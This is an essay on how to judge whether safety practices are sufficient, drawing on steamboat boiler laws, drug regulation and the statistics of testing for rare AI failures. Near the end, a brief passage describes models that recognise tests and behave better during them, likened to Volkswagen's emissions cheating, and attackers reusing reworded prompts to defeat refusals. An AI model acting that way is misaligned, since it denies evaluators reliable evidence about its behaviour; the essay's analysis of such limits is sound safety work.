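# Learning from harm, and how to tell when AI safety practices are good enough

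## Best practices, and why an immature technology makes them hard to judge

People who work with hazardous technologies develop ways of managing the hazards, such as setting a pressure limit for a boiler or testing a medicine on volunteers before it goes on sale. Best practice is the way of managing a hazard that competent people in a field currently regard as the best available, but it may still be inadequate. That possibility matters a great deal when the technology is young, and less when a practice has been used for decades. A regulator might ask the developer of a new technology how it prevents accidents and find that its measures match the best in the industry. The regulator still would not know whether those measures are enough, and quite possibly the developer would not know either.

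### Three questions about a safety measure

People doing such a review tend to conflate whether the developer follows current practice, whether that practice reduces the risk, and whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

Whether a company follows current practice, whether that practice reduces risk, and whether the remaining risk is acceptable are separate questions. Suppose a company plans to release a model that can find security flaws in software. Its main competitors use a filter that blocks requests for help in attacking real computer systems, and the company follows current practice by installing one too. The filter may achieve very little if attackers can get round it by rewording a request or can switch to a model without one. Suppose testers make a hundred attempts and the filter stops ninety-five. Whether the other five are acceptable depends on how much damage an attacker could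 do with the help. If the model can find flaws only in hobbyists' websites, many people would accept the five. If next year's model can break into hospital networks, the same filter may leave far too much risk, even though it works as well as before and the company still follows current practice.

The questions also call for different evidence. An auditor with a list of competitors' measures can find out whether a developer follows current practice. Finding out whether the practice reduces risk takes experiments or a record of real use. Somebody has to choose how much remaining risk is acceptable and answer for the choice, because no measurement can settle it. A practice is therefore "good enough", or sufficient, when it reduces risk to a level that a stated decision-maker accepts for a stated use.

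A clean record can mislead on both the second and third questions. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, by the legal scholar Edward Parson, reviews several decades of environmental and safety regulation and counts civil aviation and nuclear power among the successes. It cautions that few deaths do not prove good management, particularly where the feared accident is rare and very destructive. A few decades without such an accident may be too short a time to tell whether the risk is well managed.

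### Who sets AI safety practices in late 2026

Developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, largely write the practices they follow. They publish frontier safety frameworks, which list the dangerous capabilities they test for and the safeguards each one triggers. On 29 September 2026 leading companies agreed with President Trump on voluntary safety standards and independent audits, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised part of the terms as "police yourselves". Six companies have since accepted deadlines, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Each is to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal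 standards for its technical safety controls by 31 January 2027, so the auditors may be hired a month before the standards are in place.

Standards bodies produce consensus standards, which are written technical practices that an industry agrees on and that are voluntary unless a law adopts them. Legislators have so far relied on both these standards and industry best practices. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that California's SB 53, of September 2025, requires large frontier developers to report how their current practice incorporates national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". The legislature stated in the findings of *California SB 53* (2025) that collective safety would also depend on developers taking due care in proportion to the foreseeable risks. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin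 and Ford, 2026) counted three serious frontier AI bills in Congress at the start of December. All were still proposals, and only some included binding federal safety standards.

### Trial and error, and trial without error

Long before AI, people disagreed about how to find out whether an unproven practice works. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky described the disagreement as one between two approaches. Trial and error means using a technology, observing what goes wrong and correcting it. "Trial without error" was his critical term for requiring proof of safety before anyone tries anything.

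Wildavsky (1979) attacked that requirement in *Trial Without Error*, a letter to *American Scientist* dated 1 April 1979, a few days after the reactor accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. He argued, roughly, that people learn by discovering errors. The first models of any machine are rarely reliable, and later ones improve because early users ran into the faults. A rule that forbids every trial without a guarantee would prevent those faults from appearing, but it would also prevent anyone from correcting them. The steam engine would never have passed such a test. In his view, refusing a technology doesn't remove risk either. People who go without nuclear power still need energy, so the useful comparison is with the other sources they could get at a price they would pay.

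Wildavsky's later book *Searching for Safety* (1988) developed the letter's contrast between anticipation and resilience. Anticipation means preventing harms. Resilience means keeping the capacity to respond to harms that nobody foresaw, and trial and error builds this capacity by exposing people to small surprises. *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, a review of the book by the sociologist James Short (1990), quotes its standard of judgement: "'Net benefit,' not 'no harm,' should be the criterion of choice".

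Wildavsky thought society should try to prevent some harms rather than learn from them. In the letter he conceded that relying on resilience alone would overwhelm a society's ability to respond, and he proposed guarding in advance against only the "most likely or most dangerous" evils. In the book he also accepted that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm. But as Short reports, he preferred anticipation only where people can predict what is coming and also know what to do about it. If they have only one of these kinds of knowledge, he still recommended more resilience and less anticipation, because a misdirected precaution can do more harm than good.

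These positions conflict when a technology is immature and might fail on a large scale. The possible harm is large enough to be a reason for prevention, but so little is known that, by Wildavsky's own test, prevention may miss its target. *Risk and Safety*, a later essay by Wildavsky and Wildavsky, says that prevention requires knowing the nature of the harm, its probability, and a remedy that works without making matters worse. It calls these requirements "often impossibly" large. This is a fair reason not to be confident in prevention, but it does not show that waiting is safer.

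In *Averting Catastrophe*, Morone and Woodhouse (1988) asked when trial and error can be expected to work. They concluded that the effects of an error must be bearable and that clear information about the error must come back fairly soon. The pesticide DDT failed the second condition, since persuasive evidence of its harm took about twenty-five years to accumulate. Where either condition fails, they recommended that regulators first limit the possible damage, then test and monitor, and then tighten or relax the precautions as evidence comes in. They found that regulators of several technologies were already doing something like this, though incompletely. On their account, a society can limit the size of its errors while it learns, so the choice between Wildavsky's two approaches is less stark than his phrases suggest.

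Wildavsky added up benefits and harms across a whole society, and Short objected that this overlooks fairness. Someone injured by another person's experiment may gain little from the knowledge it produces. This objection matters when judging whether a risk is acceptable, and to whom, though it doesn't refute the claim that people learn from error.

### The Collingridge dilemma

Even people who favour trial and error have to decide when to intervene. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that they usually have to choose between two bad times to do it, a problem known as the Collingridge dilemma. To avoid a technology's present or future harms, people must know about them and be able to change the technology. Early on they can change it, but "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" (quoted in Croy, 1996,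 *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*). By the time the consequences are clear, change has become slow and costly.

Collingridge used the example of the car. In 1908 manufacturers and governments could easily have altered its design and use, but nobody could foresee the air pollution or the problems with lead in petrol. By the time these effects were obvious, decades later, the car had become hard to change. He thought this happened because technologies grow to depend on one another, so that changing one means changing many. Parson stresses that companies and users acquire an interest in keeping the technology as it is, and so resist controls.

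The dilemma helps explain why best practice is a poor guide in a technology's early years, when even practices that experts sincerely endorse are based on little experience. If greater experience later shows that a practice is inadequate, regulators will have a harder time replacing it, because equipment and habits will have developed around the technology.

Collingridge's remedy was to favour decisions that are easy to correct, where people can discover a mistake quickly and undo it cheaply. Croy reasonably objected that ease of correction costs money, and how much to spend on it depends on how frequent and severe the mistakes will be. On Collingridge's own account, nobody can estimate that early in a technology's life. Croy's solution was to deny that early ignorance is total. The electric car of 1990 was new in a sense, yet people could forecast its consequences far better than anyone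 could have forecast those of the car in 1908.

Parson's review of later cases supports Croy on this. Many new technologies do damage by familiar means, such as known pollutants from combustion, and regulators can understand the pollutant without fully understanding the machine. In other cases, including nuclear power, the risks were poorly understood but well controlled, because the danger was concentrated in a fairly small number of facilities where competent organisations could install several layers of protection. Writing well before the present generation of models, Parson put AI in a different group, among technologies so loosely defined that people struggle both to identify the risks and to aim controls at them. The difficulty is greatest for AI as a whole. A single hazard within it, such as help with breaking into computer networks, can be much more familiar.

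### Knowledge of what fails, and the will to act on it

Parson also distinguishes between knowledge and control, which discussions of accidents usually merge. Reducing a risk takes both knowledge of its causes and control, in which he includes technical skill, administrative capacity, legal authority and political support. An accident can increase both, since engineers can learn which part or procedure failed, and voters, executives and legislators can become willing to accept the burdens of a remedy. Because both often follow from the same event, people can easily mistake them for one thing and assume that only harm can provide it.

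Several cases show the difference between knowing about a risk and having the will to control it. Scientists have understood the basic mechanism of climate change for more than a century, but the will to act on that knowledge has been lacking, and Parson attributes much of the continuing dispute to interests that oppose controls. The United States and a handful of other countries acted against fluorocarbon aerosol sprays because of a scientific theory that the gases would damage the ozone layer. They had no direct evidence of harm, as Morone and Woodhouse point out, and some manufacturers protested, but the predicted damage was grave enough to create the will to act. The accident at Three Mile Island produced both knowledge and will, although it did very little physical harm to the public. Regulators rewrote rules on operator training, control panels, maintenance and emergency procedures,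 even though the average radiation dose to residents within fifty miles was less than 1 per cent of what they receive from natural and other background sources in a year.

The distinction helps in choosing a remedy. If a regulator does not know what fails, experiments, monitoring and close study of minor failures may provide some of that knowledge without anyone being hurt. If the regulator knows but cannot get a rule adopted, more experiments may change little. Public alarm can also produce a rule long before anyone knows what it should require.

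AI in 2026 is a current example. On 16 September, an advocacy coalition including Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) wrote to the leaders of the US Senate, citing that summer's AI incidents and whistleblower accounts as grounds for the government to set mandatory safety standards. The signatories complained that neither the public nor lawmakers have meaningful insight into whether companies follow best practices or even their own commitments. The incidents may well be a strong argument for acting, but a senator convinced by them would still need to learn which safeguards had failed and whether any developer had better ones.

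## How accidents became safety rules: steam boilers and medicines

An accident leads to a working safety rule only if someone reports it, an investigator finds the cause, and engineers devise and test a remedy. A legislature or standards body must then write the remedy into a code, and inspectors must enforce it.

Any of these steps can fail. Owners who expect blame may keep quiet about an accident. Investigators may lack the evidence to explain it, or blame a dead operator instead. A sound explanation may never reach the people who run the machines, and a remedy that worked in a laboratory may fail in daily use. Legislators may ignore the remedy or adopt only part of it. There may be too few inspectors, or they may be too friendly with the people they inspect.

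Nearly all of this went wrong with American steamboats in the early nineteenth century, and enough records survive for economists to estimate what the eventual rules achieved. Safety researchers still refer to the episode. In 2021, IEEE PSES's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter* reprinted Nancy Leveson's comparison of high-pressure steam engines with computer software.

### Why steamboats exploded

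Hot gases heated the water in a steamboat's boiler through metal tubes called flues, which had to stay submerged. If the water fell too low, the exposed iron overheated and weakened until the steam could burst it. Boats on the Mississippi and Ohio were especially prone to this. Their owners used high-pressure engines, which were light and cheap but powerful enough for shallow, fast rivers. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008) reports that only an inch of water covered the flues in a typical boiler. The pumps that refilled the boiler ran off the main engine and stopped whenever the boat did. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) explains that this is why most explosions happened at or near docks. Boatmen knew that explosions were linked to low water in the boiler, but they did not know why.

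Reporting was poor from the start. In 1831, a customs surveyor called repeatedly for information about a steamboat in New York harbour, but the captain was absent or indisposed every time. Voulgaris (2026), in *Written in Blood*, dates a general duty to report casualties on regulated vessels to the 1930s. The death tolls are therefore uncertain. Thomas Haldeman, a steamboat captain, counted 2,563 people killed in explosions between 1818 and 1848, while Denault's much later review found 2,221 for roughly the same period.

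In February 1830 a boiler on the *Helen McGregor* exploded at Memphis and killed perhaps sixty people. The House of Representatives asked the Treasury Secretary, Samuel Ingham, to investigate. He learned that the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for mechanics and inventors, had already begun an inquiry but could not afford experiments. Ingham agreed to pay for them, at an estimated cost of about $1,500. Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* calls this the first federal money for private research.

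The Institute's researchers, led by the scientist Alexander Dallas Bache, tested the theories of the time. They built a small glass boiler with brass ends and a three-foot iron one, and fitted both with thermometers and gauges. Their experiments showed that water inside a hot boiler did not split into hydrogen and oxygen, contrary to some engineers' belief that it did and that the hydrogen exploded. Injecting water into overheated steam lowered the pressure, and adding more lowered it further, which contradicted the theory that the water would flash into vapour and burst the boiler. To test Western boatmen's belief that only a sudden jump in pressure could cause an explosion, the team took boilers to an abandoned quarry and blew them up by raising the pressure slowly. A second group measured how heat affected the strength of iron and copper.

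The Institute delivered its findings in 1836 and 1837. It proposed regular inspections, minimum standards for equipment and crews, and penalties for breaking the rules. Few of the people who ran boilers saw the report. The Institute published a version in its own journal and printed 500 separate copies. The findings did not reach a wide readership until 1849, when the Commissioner of Patents included long extracts in a report with a print run of 10,000. In March 1840, even the Senate Committee on Commerce still claimed in a report that spray thrown into overheated steam instantly became more steam and helped to cause explosions, an idea the Institute's experiments had contradicted four years earlier.

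### A weak law in 1838 and a stronger one in 1852

In January 1838, at President Van Buren's urging, the Senate passed a steamboat safety bill, but the House would not act. On 25 April, the *Moselle* blew up near Cincinnati. Counts of the dead range from 120 to more than 180. The House then dropped its resistance, and the bill became law that summer. House members had already had access to the Institute's boiler report for two years, so the disaster changed their votes much more than it added to the information available to them.

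The *Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers*, of 7 July 1838, required a boiler inspection every six months but set no test for the boiler to pass, so an owner could comply fully and still run a boiler that nobody had tested. The owner paid the inspector five dollars for each inspection, and Langlois and colleagues say the inspectors had no other pay for the work. By 1840 the Senate committee knew of inspectors who had issued certificates without boarding the boat, on the master's word that all was well. The law provided no penalty for this.

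Congress relied instead on punishment after accidents. A crew member whose negligence killed someone faced up to ten years' hard labour for manslaughter, and courts were to treat an explosion as evidence of negligence unless the owner could show otherwise. The Waterways Journal's *Subchapter M Is the Latest in a Series of Marine Regulatory Systems* (2018) counts only 18 manslaughter prosecutions in ten years, with nine convictions that mostly led to fines. Few victims sued, partly because many owners had too little money to be worth suing.

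One of the rules may have caused explosions. The act ordered masters to open the safety valve whenever a boat stopped, to keep the pressure down. But the pump usually stopped when the boat did, so steam escaped and no fresh water replaced it. The Senate committee warned that opening the valve without pumping "tends to produce the very effect it was designed to prevent".

The amending act that the U.S. Congress passed on 30 August 1852 corrected many of these faults. It required a yearly hydrostatic test of every boiler on a passenger steamer, in which an inspector fills the boiler with cold water and pumps up the pressure. Because water hardly compresses, a weak boiler leaks or splits instead of exploding. The test pressure for high-pressure boilers was one and a half times the pressure allowed in service, so a new boiler of standard construction that would work at 110 pounds per square inch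 was tested at 165. Boats also needed water and steam gauges, and a water supply that worked whether or not they were moving. The government paid the inspectors, who had to know about boilers and also licensed engineers and pilots.

Enforcement was still uneven. In *Steamboat Inspectors* (1853), Scientific American complained that the inspectors in its district had been "too free and easy" with many owners. The inspectors complained that they had too few staff. Bernhardt reports that boats usually ran at 175 to 200 pounds per square inch, and that inspectors were satisfied if they could hold them to 170, which was still far above the statutory limit.

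Inspectors also had to deal with the Evans safety guard, which used an alloy that melted when the boiler grew too hot and so warned the engineer. The device drew on the Franklin Institute's research, and by 1855 the Treasury had put it on hundreds of boats. The engineers called it "humbug" and an intolerable nuisance, partly because they were losing control of their own machinery. Bernhardt finds that the device apparently performed poorly as well, and it had gone out of use by the early 1860s. The Institute had given good reasons to expect such a device to help, but only use on the rivers could show whether it did.

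The act had gaps too. A supporter wrote to Scientific American that same year, in *The New Steamboat Law*, that the act's framers had wanted to include ferries and tugs but gave way to opposition from Cornelius Vanderbilt and others. Voulgaris's *From Steamboat Inspection Service to U.S. Coast Guard* notes that the nine supervising inspectors had no common head until 1871. In 1865 the *Sultana* exploded near Memphis. It had a legal capacity of 376 passengers but was carrying more than 2,400, and its captain had refused to wait for full repairs to a damaged boiler. Some estimates put the dead at 1,800.

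### How much the 1852 law achieved

The best-known account of these events is the historian John Burke's *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power* (1966). As Langlois and colleagues summarise it, an unregulated industry was failing to protect its passengers. In this account, public outcry and the efforts of scientifically informed people gradually overcame the belief that an owner's self-interest was protection enough, and increasingly enlightened regulation followed.

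Langlois and colleagues questioned whether the unregulated system had been failing at all. They divided the numbers of explosions and deaths on the western rivers from 1825 to 1860 by estimates of person-miles, the combined distance travelled by all passengers and crew. Denault had compiled the explosions and deaths from newspapers, government reports and shipping directories. The table averages the yearly figures from Langlois and colleagues, with the annual counts calculated from their rates.

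| Period | Explosions a year | Deaths a year | Explosions per billion person-miles | Deaths per billion person-miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1825–1829 | 3 | 18 | 44 | 238 |
| 1847–1851 | 14 | 163 | 9 | 105 |
| 1853–1860 | 6 | 72 | 2 | 28 |

Between the late 1820s and the years just before the 1852 law, explosions per person-mile fell by about four-fifths. But travel grew so fast that the number of explosions quadrupled and the number of deaths rose ninefold. So both accounts are partly right. A steamboat passenger in 1850 was much less likely to die in an explosion than one in 1825, but public alarm rose with the number of disasters, and newspaper readers were hearing of far more deaths.

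Langlois and colleagues estimated the law's effect by regressing the logarithm of explosions per million person-miles on time, the average age of the fleet, how many people the boats carried, and an indicator equal to 1 from 1853 onwards and 0 before. The indicator's coefficient was −1.049, which means the explosion rate was about 65 per cent lower than the other variables would predict, since e^(−1.049) is about 0.35. For deaths the coefficient was −1.755, a reduction of about 83 per cent, though that equation fitted the data much less well. A similar indicator for the 1838 law was never statistically significant.

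They also projected the trend from before the 1852 law forward, which gave 9.5 explosions per billion person-miles in 1853 and 3.7 in 1860. The actual figure in both years was about 2.2. So the law seems to have brought a large improvement at once, but the gap was closing by 1860, since boats would probably have become safer without it.

It is harder to be sure that the law caused the drop. There are only eight years of data after it, and no comparable rivers without it. Several improvements spread at about the same time, including glass water gauges, stronger boiler ends and the "doctor pump", which could feed a boiler while the boat stood at a dock. Langlois and colleagues checked the timing by changing the year in which their indicator for the law began. The indicator had no significant effect when it began in 1848 or 1850, which is evidence against the idea that the new equipment had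 already caused the drop. Its effect was weaker but still significant when it began in 1854 or 1856. They also used a Chow test, which checks whether a single equation can describe the periods before and after a change, and reported a statistic of 5.31 against a threshold of 2.71. The sums of squares they print give about 3.9, which is still above the threshold. As they acknowledge, the test can't show that the law was responsible for the change. The law probably contributed substantially to the drop, partly by making every passenger boat carry equipment that the better ones already had.

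Their closing suggestion, that federal research may have mattered more than federal rules, has less support. They did not measure the effect of research, and the Institute's findings hardly circulated until 1849, when most of the long decline had already happened. The early gains more likely came from what the historian Louis Hunter called "plodding progress", the many small improvements made by mechanics and boilermakers. This is trial and error much as Wildavsky described it. It worked, but Denault observed that the first people to use a technology suffer the most from accidents.

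### Boilers on land

The steamboat acts did not cover boilers in factories, where insurers did much of the inspecting. Senators had complained in 1840 that insurance reduced an owner's risk without reducing the public's. But the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, combined insurance with inspection, so it profited by finding a bad boiler before it burst. By January 1888, according to the engineering handbook *Steam*, the company had inspected 799,582 boilers and found 522,873 defects, each of which inspectors could learn from without waiting for an explosion.

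But not every boiler was insured, and in 1897 American boilers were still exploding about once a day. In 1905 an explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people. The state enacted boiler rules in 1908, and the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published the first edition of its Boiler Code in 1914, according to the engineering magazine Design World. The code was a consensus standard that states and cities could adopt as law. Some manufacturers resisted it as government interference. By the time of the Brockton explosion, Hartford's inspectors had been recording boiler defects for almost forty years, so a lack of knowledge is a poor explanation for the delay.

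### Two medicines, two kinds of ignorance

In the autumn of 1937 a Tennessee company, Massengill, sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a new drug against bacterial infections. It had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poisonous chemical related to antifreeze, without testing whether the mixture was toxic. The product killed 71 adults and 34 children, according to The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tracked down most of the remaining stock. Selling an untested medicine was legal, so the FDA could seize the product only because it was called an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol, and it did not.

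Officials and legislators had known about this weakness for years, and a reform bill had been before Congress since 1933. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) reports that by 1937 the bill's supporters and opponents had settled most of their differences, but Congress still had not acted. President Roosevelt signed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in June 1938. According to the standards organisation USP, it required manufacturers to apply to the FDA with evidence that a new drug was safe before they could sell it. A simple animal test would have shown the company that its solvent was lethal, as the deaths did, but the deaths also created the political will to require such a test.

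Thalidomide is a harder case. The West German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling it as a sedative in 1957, and pregnant women in many countries took it for morning sickness. In 1961 two doctors, Widukind Lenz in Hamburg and William McBride in Sydney, separately connected it with an unusual number of babies born with missing or shortened limbs. The drug injured more than 10,000 children. At the time, companies did not routinely test medicines for effects on a fetus, and rats and mice are much less sensitive to this effect than humans, so the usual animal tests could easily have missed it. Better tests might have caught it, but few people were looking, and doctors learned of the danger after children were born with injuries.

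The United States avoided most of the harm from thalidomide because the 1938 act, passed after the elixir deaths, kept the drug off the general market. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, repeatedly refused to accept the American manufacturer's application and asked for more evidence of safety, partly because of a report that the drug damaged nerves in adults. The manufacturer had meanwhile given tablets to more than a thousand American doctors for trial use, and some affected children were born in the United States too.

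News of the children harmed by thalidomide helped Congress pass the Kefauver–Harris Amendments in 1962. The FDA now had to approve each new drug, whereas before, an application took effect automatically if the agency did not object in time. Manufacturers had to show that a drug was effective as well as safe, and patients in trials generally had to give informed consent. The rule on effectiveness had little to do with what had gone wrong, since thalidomide worked well as a sedative. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry since 1959, chiefly over prices, and the disaster gave him the votes for reforms he already wanted.

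### Whether people had to be hurt first

In several of these cases investigators could have found the cause without anyone being hurt, and for boilers they largely did. The Franklin Institute learned a great deal by bursting boilers in a quarry. Thalidomide and the Comet jetliner crashes of 1954 are better evidence that harm can be necessary for discovery. The case that harm creates political will looks stronger, at least in the United States, where Congress passed both the 1838 steamboat law and the 1938 drug law within about a year of a disaster, after earlier proposals had stalled.

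France, by contrast, began writing safety standards for high-pressure steam engines in 1820, soon after the machines arrived from Britain, as Fressoz describes in *Political economy of safety standards*. The senators of 1840 credited these rules with France's relatively few steamboat accidents, though France may simply have had fewer steamboats. French officials could also draw on British experience, including a parliamentary inquiry into steamboat boilers in 1817, so they were learning partly from harm elsewhere. In Britain itself, deaths alone were not enough to produce a rule. Boiler explosions killed many people in the mid-nineteenth century and led to government inquiries and repeated demands for action, yet *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain* (Bartrip, 1980) treats the subject as one where reform failed.

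Sometimes an industry asks for rules because it needs customers. In the early 1920s almost anyone in the United States could build an aeroplane and sell rides in it. Aircraft makers and airline promoters lobbied for federal regulation because they thought the public and investors would not trust flying without it. The Air Commerce Act of 1926 made the Department of Commerce responsible for licensing pilots, certifying aircraft and investigating accidents. The act was partly a response to the deaths of many pilots, but its supporters in the industry mainly wanted the business they could not win while flying had a reputation for danger.

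The cigarette industry had the opposite incentive. Smoking kills people decades later, one at a time, and through diseases that non-smokers also get, so no single disaster could reveal the danger. In 1950 researchers in Britain and the United States published strong evidence that smoking caused lung cancer. American cigarette companies responded in 1954 with the "Frank Statement", a newspaper advertisement that disputed the evidence and promised research.

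The cigarette companies had evidence about addiction that the public lacked. In 1963 Addison Yeaman, the chief lawyer of the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson, wrote in an internal memorandum that "nicotine is addictive". The US Surgeon General's report of 1964 classed smoking as a habit rather than an addiction, a judgement the office did not reverse until 1988. The memorandum became public only in 1994. Millions of smokers had died by then, but regulators could not learn from those deaths what the companies' own research had found.

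## Why testing before release cannot show that rare failures are rare enough

Experiments could expose the dangers of boilers and of Massengill's elixir without hurting anyone, and a developer that tests enough before release can reasonably hope to find failures that happen often. Rare failures are harder to find. If a product fails once in a million uses, a few thousand tests will probably miss the failure, but a hundred million uses a day will produce it about a hundred times a day.

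### The rule of three

Suppose a product fails with the same probability p each time someone uses it, and testers run n independent tests. Each test succeeds with probability 1 − p, so all n succeed with probability (1 − p)^n. If the testers see no failures, they can work out how large p would have to be to make that result surprising, which statisticians often define as happening less than 5 per cent of the time. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n, or about 3/n. After n tests without a failure, 3/n is therefore a 95 per cent upper bound on the probability of failure, a result known as the rule of three.

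If a chatbot gets through 10,000 test conversations without giving a harmful answer, the upper bound on its rate of harmful answers is 3 in 10,000, or 0.03 per cent. If people hold 100 million conversations with it every day, the test result is compatible with up to about 30,000 harmful answers a day. The true number may be much lower, or zero, but the test can't show that. A chatbot that would give 5,000 harmful answers a day would pass the same test about 60 per cent of the time.

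To bring the bound down to one harmful answer a day, the developer would need 300 million test conversations without a failure, as many conversations as the public would hold in three days. A single failure in n tests would raise the bound to about 4.7/n.

If the decision-maker accepts one rude answer in a thousand conversations, 3,000 tests without a failure are enough. Testing is not enough when a single failure could do so much damage that the acceptable failure rate is tiny.

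### How much a clean test should reassure anyone

Someone deciding whether to release a product may prefer a more direct figure, the probability that it will get through its next period of use without failing. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) calculated this probability in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. They assumed that failures occur at a constant but unknown rate λ, and that an observer who starts with no idea how reliable the product is treats every value of λ as equally plausible.

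After t0 hours without a failure, high values of λ look less plausible, and Bayes's theorem gives each value a weight of t0·e^(−λt0). For any particular λ, the chance of surviving another t hours is e^(−λt). Averaging that chance over all the weighted values of λ gives a simple answer:

chance of surviving t more hours = t0/(t0 + t)

After 1,000 hours without failure, the product has an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failure, but only about a 9 per cent chance of running for another 10,000. The observer would have to watch it run for a billion hours without failure before it had an even chance of running for another billion. If we count conversations instead of hours, the formula gives the chatbot about a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting through a day of 100 million conversations without a harmful answer.

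Littlewood and Strigini conceded that it was unrealistic to assume an observer starts from complete ignorance. So they asked what an observer would need to believe beforehand to conclude, after 1,000 hours of testing without a failure, that a system had an even chance of lasting a million hours. In one of their examples, the observer had to be 46 per cent sure of this before the test, which raised the figure only to 50 per cent. Nearly all the confidence came from what the observer already believed. A developer who is sure that a catastrophic failure is extremely unlikely may be right, but a reviewer should ask what that belief rests on, because a test of ordinary length can't have produced it.

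### Longer tests and more repairs

Aircraft engineers faced this problem decades before AI developers did. Littlewood and Strigini cite a common requirement for civil airliners of fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 1 in 10 chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

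In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long a test to this sort of standard would take. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight would fail on average once every ten billion hours. Testers running ten copies day and night would wait an average of 114,155 years to see the first failure. With 10,000 copies, they would wait an average of 114 years.

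Testing faster than real time can greatly shorten the wait in some cases. Butler and Finelli found that if a system received one input a day and each test took a tenth of a second, the wait would shrink to 1.32 years. This doesn't help with flight controls, which already process ten or more inputs a second. Chatbot developers have an advantage over aircraft engineers because they can run many conversations at once, but the public also uses a popular chatbot on an enormous scale. Someone also has to judge the answers. Butler and Finelli noted that checking an output often takes longer than producing it, which is likely to be true of a long answer about chemistry, for example.

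Developers also repair the faults they find, so a product should improve during testing. Littlewood and Strigini used a statistical model to estimate how the mean time to failure of a military-style command and control system changed as testers found and fixed faults.

| Failures so far | Total test time | Estimated mean time to next failure |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6,380 | 289 |
| 70 | 16,186 | 438 |
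| 100 | 42,015 | 776 |
| 130 | 74,364 | 1,054 |

Total test time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, but the mean time to failure rose less than fourfold. Testers tend to first find the faults that cause frequent failures, and removing these improves reliability a lot. The remaining faults take longer to find, and fixing each one improves reliability less. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large computer systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

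Butler and Finelli checked whether repairing faults could ever bring software up to the aircraft standard. They took failure data from six experimental programs and assumed, generously, that each further repair would keep cutting the failure rate by the same proportion. Finding the last fault that needed fixing would alone take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

A repair can also introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini argued that the only way to be confident in a repair is to run the repaired software for a long time without a failure. Retraining an AI model to stop one kind of harmful answer can likewise change its other answers, so clean test results from the earlier version are weaker evidence about the new one.

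### A safety method that has always worked

If testing can't provide the confidence, a developer's record of using the same safety procedure many times without failure might. Littlewood and Strigini treated each use as an independent trial with the same unknown chance of success. After n successes in n attempts, an observer who started with no view of the procedure would put the probability that it succeeds next time at (n + 1)/(n + 2).

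So if an AI developer has put ten models through one safety procedure and all ten turned out safe, the chance that the procedure fails on the next model is 1 in 12. Ten more successes would reduce this to 1 in 22, and it would take 998 successes in all to reach 1 in 1,000.

The formula starts an untried method at even odds, and the developer could fairly argue that its procedure deserves better. But Littlewood and Strigini observed that software engineers had often made strong claims for their methods with little evidence. In other ways the formula is too favorable to the developer, because it assumes that the developer knows each earlier model was safe and that the next model is like the previous ones. Some harms take years to appear, and a procedure that was adequate for ten weaker models may fail on a much more capable one.

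The success of past designs is better evidence that a new one will be reliable if engineers change as little as possible. The sociologist John Downer considers this practice central to the reliability of airliners. Littlewood and Strigini recommended the same approach for software, but warned that nobody had a convincing way to measure how similar two programs are.

### Tests that differ from real use

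All these calculations assume that the tests are a fair sample of what users will do. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that the same software can be reliable for one user and unreliable for another, because the two use it differently. They knew of no way to calculate a program's reliability in one setting from tests in another.

Chatbots are used in an unusually wide range of settings. Users may write in languages the testers don't speak, carry on a conversation for weeks, or connect the model to software the testers never saw. Small changes in wording matter too. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) cites research by Stanovsky and colleagues in which such changes made leading language models switch between refusing and complying with harmful requests at rates of 5 to 20 per cent. If testers try only one wording of a request, they learn fairly little from a refusal about how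 the model would respond to the others. A hundred wordings of one request are also not a hundred independent tests, because a model that refuses one is more likely to refuse the next.

Some users will search for failures on purpose. An attacker who finds a prompt that causes a failure can use it thousands of times and publish it for others. A failure that would occur once in ten million ordinary conversations may then occur every day, and testers could not have predicted how often from a sample of ordinary conversations.

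Some models can also recognise that they are being tested. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, its results may be a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere. Until 2015, regulators had the same problem with Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software detected official emissions tests and fully cut pollution only during them. Investigators found this by measuring emissions on the road. Running more of the official tests would not have exposed it.

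### Forecasting rare failures from smaller samples

Researchers have recently tried to learn more from each test. Counting failures treats every harmless answer alike, whether the chance of a harmful one was 1 in 100 or 1 in a billion. But a language model usually produces its answers partly by chance, so it can answer the same question differently each time. Researchers can therefore estimate how likely each question is to get a harmful answer, even if the model doesn't give one during the test.

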